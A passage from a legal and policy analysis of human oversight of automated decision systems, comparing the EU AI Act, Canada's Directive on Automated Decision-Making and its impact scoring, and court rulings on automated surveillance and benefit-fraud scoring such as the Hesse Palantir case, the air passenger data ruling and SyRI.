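Other parts of the article contain similar qualifications. Overseers must have the abilities listed above only "as appropriate and proportionate". A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever they consider the second check disproportionate. "Disproportionate" there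 refers to the burden on the authorities, so it is an argument about the ceiling on oversight. It does not establish whether a wrongly matched traveller is safe without the second check, and a wrong match at a border can seriously harm someone.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government goes further in fixing how much oversight is required. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since 2019 to systems that federal departments use in administrative decisions about the public. It covers technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgment, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign off at the end.

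Each system gets one of four impact levels. Level I is for decisions with little effect that the department can easily reverse, and Level IV is for very serious effects that are irreversible and perpetual. The Government of Canada last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table shows the main oversight requirements from its draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted text has different clause numbers and may differ in other details.

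| Requirement (2024 draft) | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice must also direct people to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert; review or summary published | As Level II | At least two qualified experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
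| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Also an individual explanation when the department refuses a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |

A department finds its level by filling in the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25 per cent of that maximum means Level I, and Levels II, III and IV start at 26, 51 and 76 per cent. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, the tool takes 15 per cent off its risk score.

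Suppose a Canadian version of the benefits office scores 95 points for risk, or 56 per cent. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the office earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, its risk score falls to just under 81, or 48 per cent. That puts it at Level II, where the system may decide alone. With 61 points, it would have got no reduction. One point in a questionnaire that the department fills in itself can therefore determine whether a person decides a claimant's case.

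The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so an office that has never counted its wrong visits can score as less risky than one that has. The weight formula had the same weakness, but there the burden of proof could correct it. A fixed score has no burden of proof, so whoever writes the questions has to correct the weakness.

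A system's level determines what its department must do. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 points and Level 1 to a machine-learning system that helps staff manage employment insurance work. The rules at the time did not require the department to notify anyone or seek a peer review, but the 2024 draft would require notice for Level 1 systems.

### Certainty, cost and equal treatment

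Categories appeal partly because people can know where they stand. An official who grades a reviewed home visit as a moderate intrusion gets 2/2 from the weight formula and may run the system, while a colleague in a neighbouring town who still considers it serious gets 4/2 and may not. Two claimants with the same circumstances then get different protection because of a disagreement that neither of them can see. A rule that every flag needs a caseworker treats both claimants alike.

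Categories can also save money. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that detailed rules cost more to write than general standards but less to apply, so a rule makes more sense the more often the same situation arises. If three hundred benefits offices want much the same scoring system, three hundred separate proportionality assessments would waste officials' time. The argument is much weaker for a unique system, since lawmakers would be writing a rule to use once.

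However, a rule gives the wrong answer in some of the cases it covers. The leaflet scheme is labelled "high-risk" although a mistake wastes only postage, while a harmful system escapes the label if nobody thought to list its field. Supporters of categories accept these errors for the sake of certainty, but it is less clear how much certainty categories provide.

In the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, one reason the European Union gives for the delay is that compliance was more burdensome than expected, because the technical standards and the national bodies that enforce the Act were late. A company could know that its system was high-risk and still not know what to build. Canada has had a similar problem. Someone who worked on its directive told a parliamentary hearing, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that departments asked what standard they had to meet and that nobody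 had developed one. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed EU, British and American policy documents and found that they often relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because experts don't agree on what makes an explanation valid.

So categories have worked better for deciding who owes oversight than for defining good oversight. Better measurement could narrow that gap. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests in a checklist that organisations track how many errors their reviewers detect and how often those reviewers override the system. Article 14 contains no fixed minimum, but a regulator could use such figures to set one.

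### Product safety and rights

Laux and Ruschemeier object instead that the AI Act handles oversight with tools from product safety law. That law puts most duties on the maker, with good reason, since the maker of a faulty heater can fix it for every household at once. Article 14 follows the same pattern, so the provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

But automation bias occurs in the deployer's office. Psychologists trace it to the system's design, but also to the individual reviewer, her motivation and her organisation. A provider can put a warning on the screen but has little control over how many files a manager expects reviewers to clear in a morning. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent staff, but Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the problem. They also point out that a system's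 tendency to encourage over-reliance doesn't affect whether the Act classes it as high-risk.

Their main remedy is for the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would probably improve warnings and screens, but it would leave most of the responsibility where it is.

The mismatch goes beyond automation bias. A safe heater is safe in nearly any house, so an inspector can test it once. The office's scoring system can be harmless in one use and unlawful in another with the same code, so certifying the system cannot settle whether a particular use is justified. This is the strongest reason for including something like Article 14(3) in the categories, and it is also why the categories provide less certainty than their supporters hoped.

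### Rights that nobody should weigh

Supporters of categories usually accept weighing, as long as the legislature does it once and for everyone. Some constitutional theorists object to weighing itself.

Part of their objection is incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between two things. Preventing fraud and leaving people undisturbed at home are both valuable, but there seems to be no unit that measures both. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, complained in 1988 that this sort of weighing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". If that is right, a judge who announces that the benefits outweigh the intrusion is presenting a preference as a measurement.

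The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a further objection in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He distinguishes norms, which either bind or don't, from values, which people can realise to a greater or lesser degree and trade against one another. He argues that courts that balance treat rights as values. Any right can then lose to a sufficiently attractive policy, and the "fire wall" that rights are supposed to put around a person comes down. This objection would stand even if courts had a perfect unit of measurement, because Habermas objects to trading rights away at all.

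Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), argued that balancing lets courts consider reasons that a right exists to exclude. A right to free expression, for example, does little for the people who need it if it gives way when enough people take offence. Yet in *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the Austrian authorities' seizure of a satirical film about Christian figures after weighing free expression against the religious feelings of the local Catholic majority.

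Grégoire Webber's *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009) objects that proportionality leaves people with claims rather than rights. A claim to privacy, for example, holds only until the state produces a good enough reason to override it. Webber would have legislatures spell out what each right requires in particular circumstances, after which the right would be conclusive. In practice this could look a lot like the categories of the AI Act, although Webber's legislature would be defining the right, while the EU's lawmakers regard themselves as balancing rights against other aims.

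Francisco Urbina, in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017), argues that defenders of the test face a dilemma. If balancing means maximising the total of rights and public goods, it fails because rights and public goods have no common measure and because rights lose their priority. If it means open-ended moral reasoning about what is justified, it avoids those problems but gives judges almost no legal guidance, and people turn to law partly because they want something firmer than a judge's moral opinion.

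### The replies

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, answered the first charge in *Proportionality* (2012) by proposing a common scale, the social importance of each side at the margin. A court should compare the importance of the extra fraud this measure would catch with the importance of preventing the extra harm it would do, rather than compare privacy with fraud prevention as such. Barak also denied that limiting a right erodes it. In his view, the claimant's right to privacy keeps its full scope, so the state has to justify each limit on it.

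Virgílio Afonso da Silva's *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011) replies that people routinely rank things without a common measure. Anyone can see, for example, that a dawn search of someone's home to recover two pounds is unjustified. Such comparisons require only a concrete choice between options, which a court always has.

Both replies seem enough to defeat the claim that balancing is impossible, but they help less with close cases, which are the ones that reach the higher courts. If a judge can rank the two pounds against the dawn search but can't rank 500 frauds against 1,500 wrong visits, the method works best in cases that people could decide without it. Defenders can fairly reply that any legal method is harder to apply in close cases.

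Kai Möller, in *Proportionality: Challenging the critics* (2012), replied to the other charge by distinguishing two things that lawyers call balancing. One is adding up interests. The other is moral argument about which interest should prevail, in which a court can give no weight to some reasons, such as a majority's distaste for a minority. On this view, even if *Otto-Preminger* was a bad decision, it would not follow that the test is bad.

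This is a good answer to Tsakyrakis, but it accepts the second half of Urbina's dilemma. It also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to set oversight. Part of the appeal of the weight formula was that an official could fill in the grades and an outsider could check them. If the result depends mainly on moral argument, the official in the benefits office needs to be good at it, and the formula adds little.

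Courts that use the test still keep some things out of it. The European Convention allows no exceptions to its ban on torture, so a state can't justify torture by pointing to the lives it hoped to save. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, however many people on the ground it might save. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter similarly requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right. Both sides therefore accept that some things should not be weighed, but they disagree about how many, and about whether any use of AI is among them.

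### Surveillance with safeguards

For AI, the critics worry that balancing will approve almost any surveillance once the state adds enough safeguards. Suppose a government wants to scan everyone's messages for signs of terrorist plots, and a court considers both the intrusion and the benefit serious. The weight formula then gives 4/4, a stalemate, which already permits the scanning. If a safeguard reduces the intrusion to moderate, the result is 2/4, and the benefit clearly outweighs the intrusion. The formula has no separate term for the number of people whose messages the government reads.

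Campaigners believe this has already happened. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the mass screening of air passengers' data, subject to limits and manual review. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) objected that the review requirement left no real limit on how error-prone the screening could be. Access Now's *In a bittersweet ruling, EU Court of Justice allows EU-wide border surveillance* called for a ban on the automated profiling of travellers.

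A supporter of proportionality would answer that the safeguards help, since a traveller is better off if an officer properly checks their match than if nobody checks it. The test can also reject a system that doesn't work. But the suitability requirement is easy to meet, because even a small contribution to a sufficiently grave aim satisfies it.

Critics who take this line want lawmakers to ban some uses outright, and they want some oversight for everyone, whatever the balance of costs and benefits.

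Two recent bans show what the first demand involves. The Digital Omnibus prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans come into force on 2 December 2026. The lawmakers still felt they had to defend the bans as proportionate, and the preamble to the amending regulation describes them as justified and closely tailored limits on free expression and the freedom to run a business. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. The provider of a system not meant for such material breaks the law only if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

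An opponent of weighing can accept that the lawmakers weighed the company's freedom to sell software, because they didn't ask how much profit would justify a fake nude photograph of someone. It is consistent to hold that the company's claim can be weighed but the victim's can't. On that view, the minimum level of oversight can be absolute for some uses, while the maximum still depends on proportionality.

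The second demand, that oversight is owed to everyone, gives oversight a different purpose. Under the weight formula, a letter giving a claimant reasons is justified only if it makes the intrusion lighter. But if she has a right to reasons because the state is acting against her, the office owes her the letter even if no letter has ever changed a result.

The word "everyone" still has to be defined. If it means that a caseworker must read the file of each of the 100,000 people the invented office scores, at half an hour a file, the office needs 50,000 hours a year, or nearly thirty full-time staff, and most of the files would lead to no action. If it means everyone the system flags, the reading takes 1,000 hours, but the right then depends on what the office proposes to do to the person, which again requires a judgment about seriousness. Notice is much easier to guarantee to everyone because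 it takes so little work. The Canadian draft requires both notice and a published explanation of the system at all four levels.

### Where the three positions part

Supporters of proportionality, fixed categories and rights that cannot be weighed disagree about principles, but much of their dispute depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

If judges who apply the proportionality test keep deriving specific duties from it, such as who must review a match and what the record must contain, then the test offers more certainty than its critics allow. If they only call for "adequate safeguards", lawmakers will have to fill in the rest with categories. Opponents of weighing will look instead at whether any court applying the test has refused a use outright when it could have added another safeguard.

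Ineffective oversight would weaken the case for proportionality most, because review that misses the system's mistakes can't justify the scoring. It would also weaken the case for fixed categories, which write the same useless review into law for a whole class of systems. The case for a right to reasons would still hold, because it never depended on reducing errors, though the right would not be worth much if officials approved decisions without thinking about them.

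If different officials, given the same file, reach the same grade, the argument from equal treatment loses most of its force. If they don't, categories look better, as long as officials can agree on which category a system belongs in. Opponents of weighing would expect disagreement, but agreement wouldn't refute them. Habermas suspected that judges who balance simply follow custom, and people who share a custom will agree.

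Proportionality may be hard to apply to open-ended agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal and choose their own steps, tools and data. The test compares a measure with its aim, so someone must be able to describe the measure beforehand. Sorting systems into categories raises a related problem, since the AI Act classifies most systems by the purpose their provider intends, and an agent may have no purpose narrower than doing what its user wants. Bans on particular results, such as the one on fake intimate images, may work better for agents because they apply however the system produced the result.

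## How courts have judged automated surveillance

Judges have been writing about safeguards for wiretaps and police files for decades, so surveillance is a good place to check whether the proportionality test produces specific oversight duties. Their most detailed discussion of automated analysis concerns a police platform in the German state of Hesse.

### The Hesse police platform

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It joins databases that officers used to search one at a time, and shows links between people, places, objects and events. The state parliament gave police a legal power to use it in 2018. Hamburg copied most of the law's wording in 2019, but its police had not yet used the power when the two laws came before Germany's constitutional court.

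According to *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February on both laws, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of those cases they were trying to avert a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, meaning officers were trying to prevent serious crime before any particular danger had appeared.

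Many of the people in the data had done nothing to attract police attention. hessenDATA automatically took in data from the case management system, where officers record complaints, traffic accidents and witnesses' details. The state's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in that system was "uninvolved", because anyone recorded there was involved by definition. The platform could also use lists of the phones that had connected to a particular mobile mast. One such list contained around 100,000 pieces of data, and two years' worth of lists were accessible, although the ministry said officers used them only to avert dangers.

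The judges ruled only on whether the laws set a high enough bar for precautionary searches. They dismissed the rest of the complaint without considering its merits, because the complainants had not explained well enough how the other rules might violate their rights. They therefore did not decide whether the two states had adequate rules on transparency, legal remedies or AI, and their comments on oversight are guidance for future laws.

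The judges dealt with the early steps of the test quickly. They accepted that helping the police find signs of serious crime in a growing mass of data was a legitimate aim. They covered suitability in one sentence, without figures on crimes prevented, and found the power necessary because no milder method would produce the same findings equally well. Nearly all the rest of the long judgment is balancing, as one would expect from Petersen's account of German practice.

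### Old data, new intrusion

German law has long limited what the police can do with data they already hold. Under purpose limitation, the authority that collected the data may use it again for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, judges ask whether the police could lawfully collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. If detectives tapped a phone to find a kidnapped child, they could not use the recordings to solve a shoplifting case. The rules are stricter for recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked devices, which officers can't use as mere leads.

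The judges held that automated analysis can need further justification even when officers follow all these rules. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people linked the data themselves, and their working hours limited how much they could find out. Hesse bought the software to remove that limit. With enough data, a program can build a profile of someone's movements, habits and friendships that no officer would have had time to compile. It can also bring suspicion on someone nobody had considered.

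### What makes a search more intrusive

The severity of the new intrusion depends mainly on the type and amount of data and on the method. The judges said a legislature could limit the data by excluding records from intelligence services, social networks or other states, leaving out biometric data, setting deletion dates, covering only suspects and their close contacts, or requiring an officer to add each file by hand. Giving fewer officers access also reduces the intrusion, because they are likely to run fewer searches. The judges also considered it a point in the platform's favour that a check takes seconds and that the police do nothing further to a person when it finds no match.

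The least intrusive search method is a simple cross-check, in which an officer types in a name and gets the records that mention it. A search becomes more intrusive as the program takes more steps by itself. A legislature can reduce the intrusion by capping the number of steps the program takes before a person has to prompt it again.

The intrusion also grows as the search becomes more open-ended. An officer looking for a grey van near three burgled jewellers has a case to guide the search. Without a search term connected to known facts, the program looks for statistical oddities, links them to other records, and turns up people the police had no reason to look for. An AI agent that chose its own searches would presumably intrude even more. The judges ruled that the police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns when there are neither specific grounds nor statutory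 limits on the method.

The severity of an intrusion also depends on the results the software produces. A program that maps dangerous places intrudes less than one that evaluates individuals, and the judges regarded machine estimates of how dangerous a particular person is as especially serious. Error-prone software, a risk of discrimination, and connections that nobody can check all add to the severity. Several of these factors would count against the hypothetical benefits office, since it scores individuals and raises three wrong flags for every right one, though its claimants at least know that it holds their records.

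The judges also graded each power by the widest use its wording allowed, although they had heard at length that the police did not use their powers to the full, did not intend to, and could not with current technology. A police force therefore can't lower the grade through voluntary restraint. For limits on use to count, Hesse had to put them in a statute or in published rules that a statute required.

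### What the police must show

The more serious the intrusion, the stronger the grounds the police need before they may analyse anything, and the more important the interest they must be protecting. An expert's written evidence to the German Bundestag describes this as a stepped model.

| Severity of the analysis | What the law must require before the police use it |
|---|---|
| Serious, such as detailed profiles of people's movements or relationships | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest |
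| Less serious, because the law narrows the data and methods | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest without such a danger |
| No more revealing than officers could realistically have managed by hand, only faster; or aimed only at places | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

The particularly weighty interests are life, limb and liberty, the existence or security of the state, and infrastructure that is vital to society. An identifiable danger exists only if specific facts indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved, at least well enough for the police to aim the measure mostly at those people. General experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

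The judges did no arithmetic, but Alexy's weight formula gives the same thresholds. If an identifiable danger counts as reliable evidence (1) and a precautionary worry as merely plausible evidence (1/2), a serious intrusion (4) is balanced only by a grave interest with reliable evidence (4 × 1). A moderate intrusion (2) is balanced by either a grave interest with plausible evidence (4 × 1/2) or a moderate interest with reliable evidence (2 × 1), which matches the "either, or" in the middle row. Alexy worked largely from this court's decisions, so the fit is partly by design. Still, officials who agreed on the grades would have a fair chance of predicting the threshold.

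The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on data or methods, so they needed the strictest threshold. But they required only a "justified individual case" and a link to a list of serious offences. The Hesse police said they went further in practice, looking for facts suggesting that someone had already committed a listed offence and then assessing whether similar ones would follow. But they had not published this practice, and for some types of crime they assumed that more would follow. The ministry also said it routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every search.

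Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 because the platform was already in operation, but only under conditions the judges wrote. Officers needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious crime and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. They had to exclude data from phone taps, undercover investigators and other serious intrusions. They also had to confirm in writing in each case that these conditions held and that the data was suited to preventing the expected crime.

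### Oversight on every step

One paragraph of the judgment sets oversight requirements that apply at every level of severity. Even a power that otherwise needs only purpose limitation must come with transparency, legal remedies for individuals and administrative oversight. Because the police may run so many searches, the judges allow a graduated system in which independent data protection officers share the work with officers inside the police, and checks can be random. The police must give written reasons in each case for analysing particular data to prevent particular crimes. Complex matching has high error rates, so a law that allows it must include safeguards against errors and may have to provide for the state to monitor how the software performs over time.

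The judges end the paragraph by noting that the specific requirements for these additional safeguards were not the subject of the case. They did not say how many searches should be checked. At 14,000 uses a year, checking one search in a hundred would mean 140 files, and checking one in ten would mean 1,400. Random checks of this kind also mostly establish whether an officer had lawful grounds to search, not whether the person the program found had anything to do with a crime. The paragraph does not require a second person to confirm a result before the police act on it.

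The judges were stricter about self-learning systems, meaning software that refines its own search profiles or creates new ones. As the software learns, its results become harder to check, and the state may eventually no longer be able to oversee it. The police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards, which the judges did not spell out. If a legislature wants to allow analysis before there is any identifiable danger, it must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. The police therefore need stronger grounds to use a system that nobody can properly check.

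Otherwise the judges mostly kept oversight separate from the severity of the intrusion. In the benefits office example, a caseworker's review lowered the intrusion from serious to moderate, which made the scoring lawful. In the German scheme, limits on data and methods are the main way to reduce the intrusion. Oversight helps only slightly, for instance when safeguards catch the software's errors, and a police force that promised excellent auditing would still need an identifiable danger to search everything it holds. This partly answers the worry that courts will approve any surveillance with enough safeguards, although a legislature can still get approval by narrowing the search.

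### The second round in Germany

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, counts nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of the security services in which the court likewise asked legislators to repair a power rather than forbidding it altogether. After 2023, federal and state governments began a wave of new laws on police data analysis. A federal bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would add automated analysis across separate cases to the code of criminal procedure.

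Hesse rewrote its law in 2023. The civil rights organisation GFF, which had brought the first complaints, filed another in June 2024. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the state had left essential rules to the police. In July 2025 GFF also challenged Bavaria's law, under which the police use a Palantir-based platform called VeRA. GFF writes that the police had run VeRA for at least a year with no legal basis. GFF lists both cases as pending, and *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview with the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz from 1 December, describes Hesse's law as once more before the constitutional court. A third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, ended without a ruling on the merits. The state amended its law extensively in late 2025, the court declined to hear the case in February 2026, and the police there may still use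 Gotham. In Hesse the opposition Greens have also applied to the state's own constitutional court, with an application drafted by Kalscheuer and Harding, *Normenkontrollantrag* (2025).

The new Hesse law contains a version of the court's scale. The more officers have access, the less data they may see, and the analysis may be more complex when the occasion is more serious. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a submission to the court from a German hackers' association, argue that such principles hardly constrain the software. Two fundamentally different platforms could both comply, because the weights, match thresholds and methods depend on configuration and on the supplier's updates. In December 2024 Hesse also lifted its restrictions on AI.

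Their most useful evidence concerns oversight. They say the law requires the police to log who opens the application, but not what the system then does with the data. A data protection officer may therefore have no way to find out later which records went into an analysis or which version of the software produced it. They also describe a 2023 review of Palantir's software in Bavaria by the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology. The review cost €430,000, examined the system at one point in time, and did not estimate how often the software raises false alarms. The Chaos Computer Club supported the Bavarian complaint, so it is not neutral, but its point about logs is easy to check against the statute. If that point is right, Hesse could meet a requirement for "oversight" even though its overseers could not tell whether the platform was working.

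Other German lawyers think legislators have neglected the limits on data that the court recommended, and Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging the records of suspects, victims and witnesses into one permanent pool is a serious interference even before anyone runs a search, and that the current laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods for it. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that bills to extend the technology to the federal police forces leave questions about human control, discrimination and effective legal remedies unanswered.

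The vague guidance on oversight has therefore not led legislators to work out the details themselves. EU law may supply some of them. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers these tools usually high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the duties in Article 14 would apply to them from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Screening air passengers

The EU's Court of Justice went further on human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19, 21 June 2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the system under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a national police unit. The unit compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria that describe the travel patterns of terrorists or serious criminals. It can screen everyone on a flight this way without suspecting any of them.

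EU judges allow limits on privacy and data protection only when strictly necessary. They upheld the EU directive on air passenger data by reading it narrowly. States may use the data only against terrorism and against serious crime that has at least an indirect link to air travel. They may cover all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Without such a threat, they must choose particular routes or airports based on evidence. After six months, they may no longer keep the data of passengers who have shown no sign of risk, although the directive allowed five years.

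These are again thresholds and limits on data, but the judges also had evidence of the system's error rate. When officers individually reviewed the automated matches from 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of every six people had been matched wrongly. The rate in the invented benefits office is slightly lower, at three in four. The judges accepted that the errors limited the system's usefulness, but they did not reject it at the suitability step. They concluded that its suitability depended essentially on the officers who check the matches afterwards.

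The judges said these officers must review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on. States must give them clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a matched passenger may really be involved in a crime, so that officers treat passengers alike. The unit must keep records so that others can verify whether the processing was lawful. If an officer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities must in principle prefer the officer's conclusion.

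A passenger must also be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though not necessarily learn the criteria themselves, so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria, and so must she, except where that would threaten state security. A general description of the screening would not be enough for this review.

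The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They relied partly on the directive's use of the term "pre-determined" criteria. They also reasoned that nobody may be able to tell why an opaque program matched a passenger, which would deprive her of an effective remedy. The German judges cited this passage eight months later. The ruling leaves room for a model that learned from past data and then stays fixed until people approve a change, though its opacity could still be a problem.

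This is the clearest case of a court setting an amount of oversight, since officers must check every match and need not check any passengers the system passes. For the benefits office, the same rule would mean reading all 2,000 flagged files and none of the other 98,000. The judges derived the rule only partly from the proportionality test, because the legislature had already required individual human review in the directive and forbidden decisions with serious effects based on automated processing alone. The judges made those requirements more precise and treated them as indispensable, but it is hard to say whether they would have created them for a directive that had none. EDRi's objection that the ruling sets no limit on how error-prone the screening may be also still stands.

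### Bulk interception in Britain

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights judged surveillance that starts without a suspect. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, journalists and campaign groups complained about Britain's power to intercept communications in bulk from international cables. The intelligence agencies discarded most of what they collected and searched the rest with "selectors", such as email addresses.

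The judges did not rule out bulk interception, which they considered within each state's margin of appreciation, but they recognised that they could not simply carry over the safeguards for ordinary phone tapping. Requiring the police to have reasonable suspicion against a person makes no sense when the purpose is to discover unknown threats, so the judges relied on controls over the process instead.

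The judges divided the process into four stages: the interception, the application of selectors, the analysts' examination of the results, and the later storage and sharing of the material. Each stage intrudes further than the one before. The judges required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the start, and independent supervisors must oversee it and be able to review it afterwards. Analysts who use a selector tied to an identifiable person must record why it is justified and get someone else's internal approval beforehand.

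The judges assessed the British system as a whole. It had an independent commissioner who inspected the agencies, and a tribunal that could hear complaints from people who had no proof that anyone had watched them. The judges rated both highly but found that they did not make up for missing checks beforehand, so the system violated the right to privacy. A government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of selectors the agencies would use, and nobody had to approve selectors linked to individuals before the agencies used them.

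This finding on oversight is stronger than anything in the German judgment, because the timing and independence of a check decided the case. It is also specific enough for a government to act on. Britain had already replaced the contested law by then, and the new one requires a judicial commissioner to approve the minister's warrants. In a separate opinion, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected that the majority had accepted untargeted interception too easily and opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe. To someone with that objection, the detail about selectors only makes untargeted interception look more respectable.

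### A protester on the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of him on a social media channel and apparently used face recognition to identify him. They arrested him on the metro a week later, apparently with the help of live face recognition cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration that used a quickly assembled object.

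In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition, although Glukhin could not prove it. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or to give the person concerned access to such a record, and the government did not deny that they had used it. The lack of a record could easily have ended the case before anyone considered proportionality.

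The European judges criticised Russian law for setting no limits on when, why and against whom the police could use face recognition, and for lacking safeguards such as an authorisation procedure, supervision and remedies. In 2020, British judges had similarly found that a Welsh police force's rules left officers too much discretion. Without treating the missing rules as decisive, the European judges went on to ask whether this use was necessary in a democratic society. They held that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification. Glukhin had endangered nobody and his offence was minor, and they concluded that using the technology to find and arrest a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

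The judges ruled against the use because of its purpose, so having an officer confirm every match would not have changed the result. The cameras had in any case identified the right man.

### How far the judges got

Opponents of weighing asked whether a court applying the test would ever refuse a use when it could have added another safeguard. The court in *Glukhin* did refuse, though the case was an easy one and the ruling leaves the technology available for use against serious crime. The German judges also refused unlimited precautionary searching, which oversight could not have made lawful. In both cases, the state could still try again with a more serious purpose or a narrower search. Objections to untargeted surveillance as such have failed in both European courts.

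The cases suggest that the proportionality test gives more certainty than its critics might expect, but mainly about when a system may run. An official can use the German scale to tell that an open-ended search needs stronger grounds than a name check. Where the judges dealt with oversight, they mostly specified the kind of check required and when it must take place. They asked for written reasons, independent approval beforehand, individual review of matches and a record that someone can inspect. They did not say how long a reviewer should spend on a match, how large a random sample should be or what error rate would be too high.

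This is partly because constitutional judges often review a statute before they have much evidence of how a system performs, and they answer only what complainants have argued properly. In the German case, the court was silent on the oversight points because the complainants had failed to argue them properly. Supporters of the test may also be content with this silence, since they want parliament to choose within the limits that judges set. But since 2023, several German legislatures have had that choice and seem to have used it mainly to widen the power to search.

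The passenger ruling also assumes that the officers' checks are accurate, which the judges did not test. Officers rejected five in six matches, which suggests that they were doing more than approving the computer's output. But because this figure comes from the officers' own decisions, it doesn't show how many of the remaining matches were also wrong, or how many real suspects the officers cleared.

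## How courts have judged automated decisions about individuals

Tax offices, benefits agencies and lenders also use automated scores, usually for people not suspected of a crime. Campaigners have asked judges to stop some of these systems altogether, while individuals who were refused a loan or a phone contract have asked only for an explanation of their own result.

### A Dutch search for benefit fraud

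The invented benefits office closely resembles a real case in the Netherlands. From 2014, a Dutch law let the government use the *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) to search public records for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Several civil society groups challenged the law in court, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), three judges of The Hague District Court held that the law violated the right to private life.

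A SyRI project started when two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run one. They sent their files to a foundation, which replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files, and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more for rarer signs. When someone's total reached a cut-off, the foundation restored their identity and passed the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate. If the analysts thought the person was worth investigating, the minister sent a risk report to the bodies that had asked for the project.

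The law listed 17 categories of data that a project could use, including work, taxes, fines, housing, property, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether someone had health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine personal data that would not qualify. An earlier project, in 2005, had needed far less data. Officials checked the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against their water consumption.

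The government had to announce each project in the official gazette but did not have to tell people that it had used their data. A risk report on someone could stay on a register for two years without that person knowing, unless they asked.

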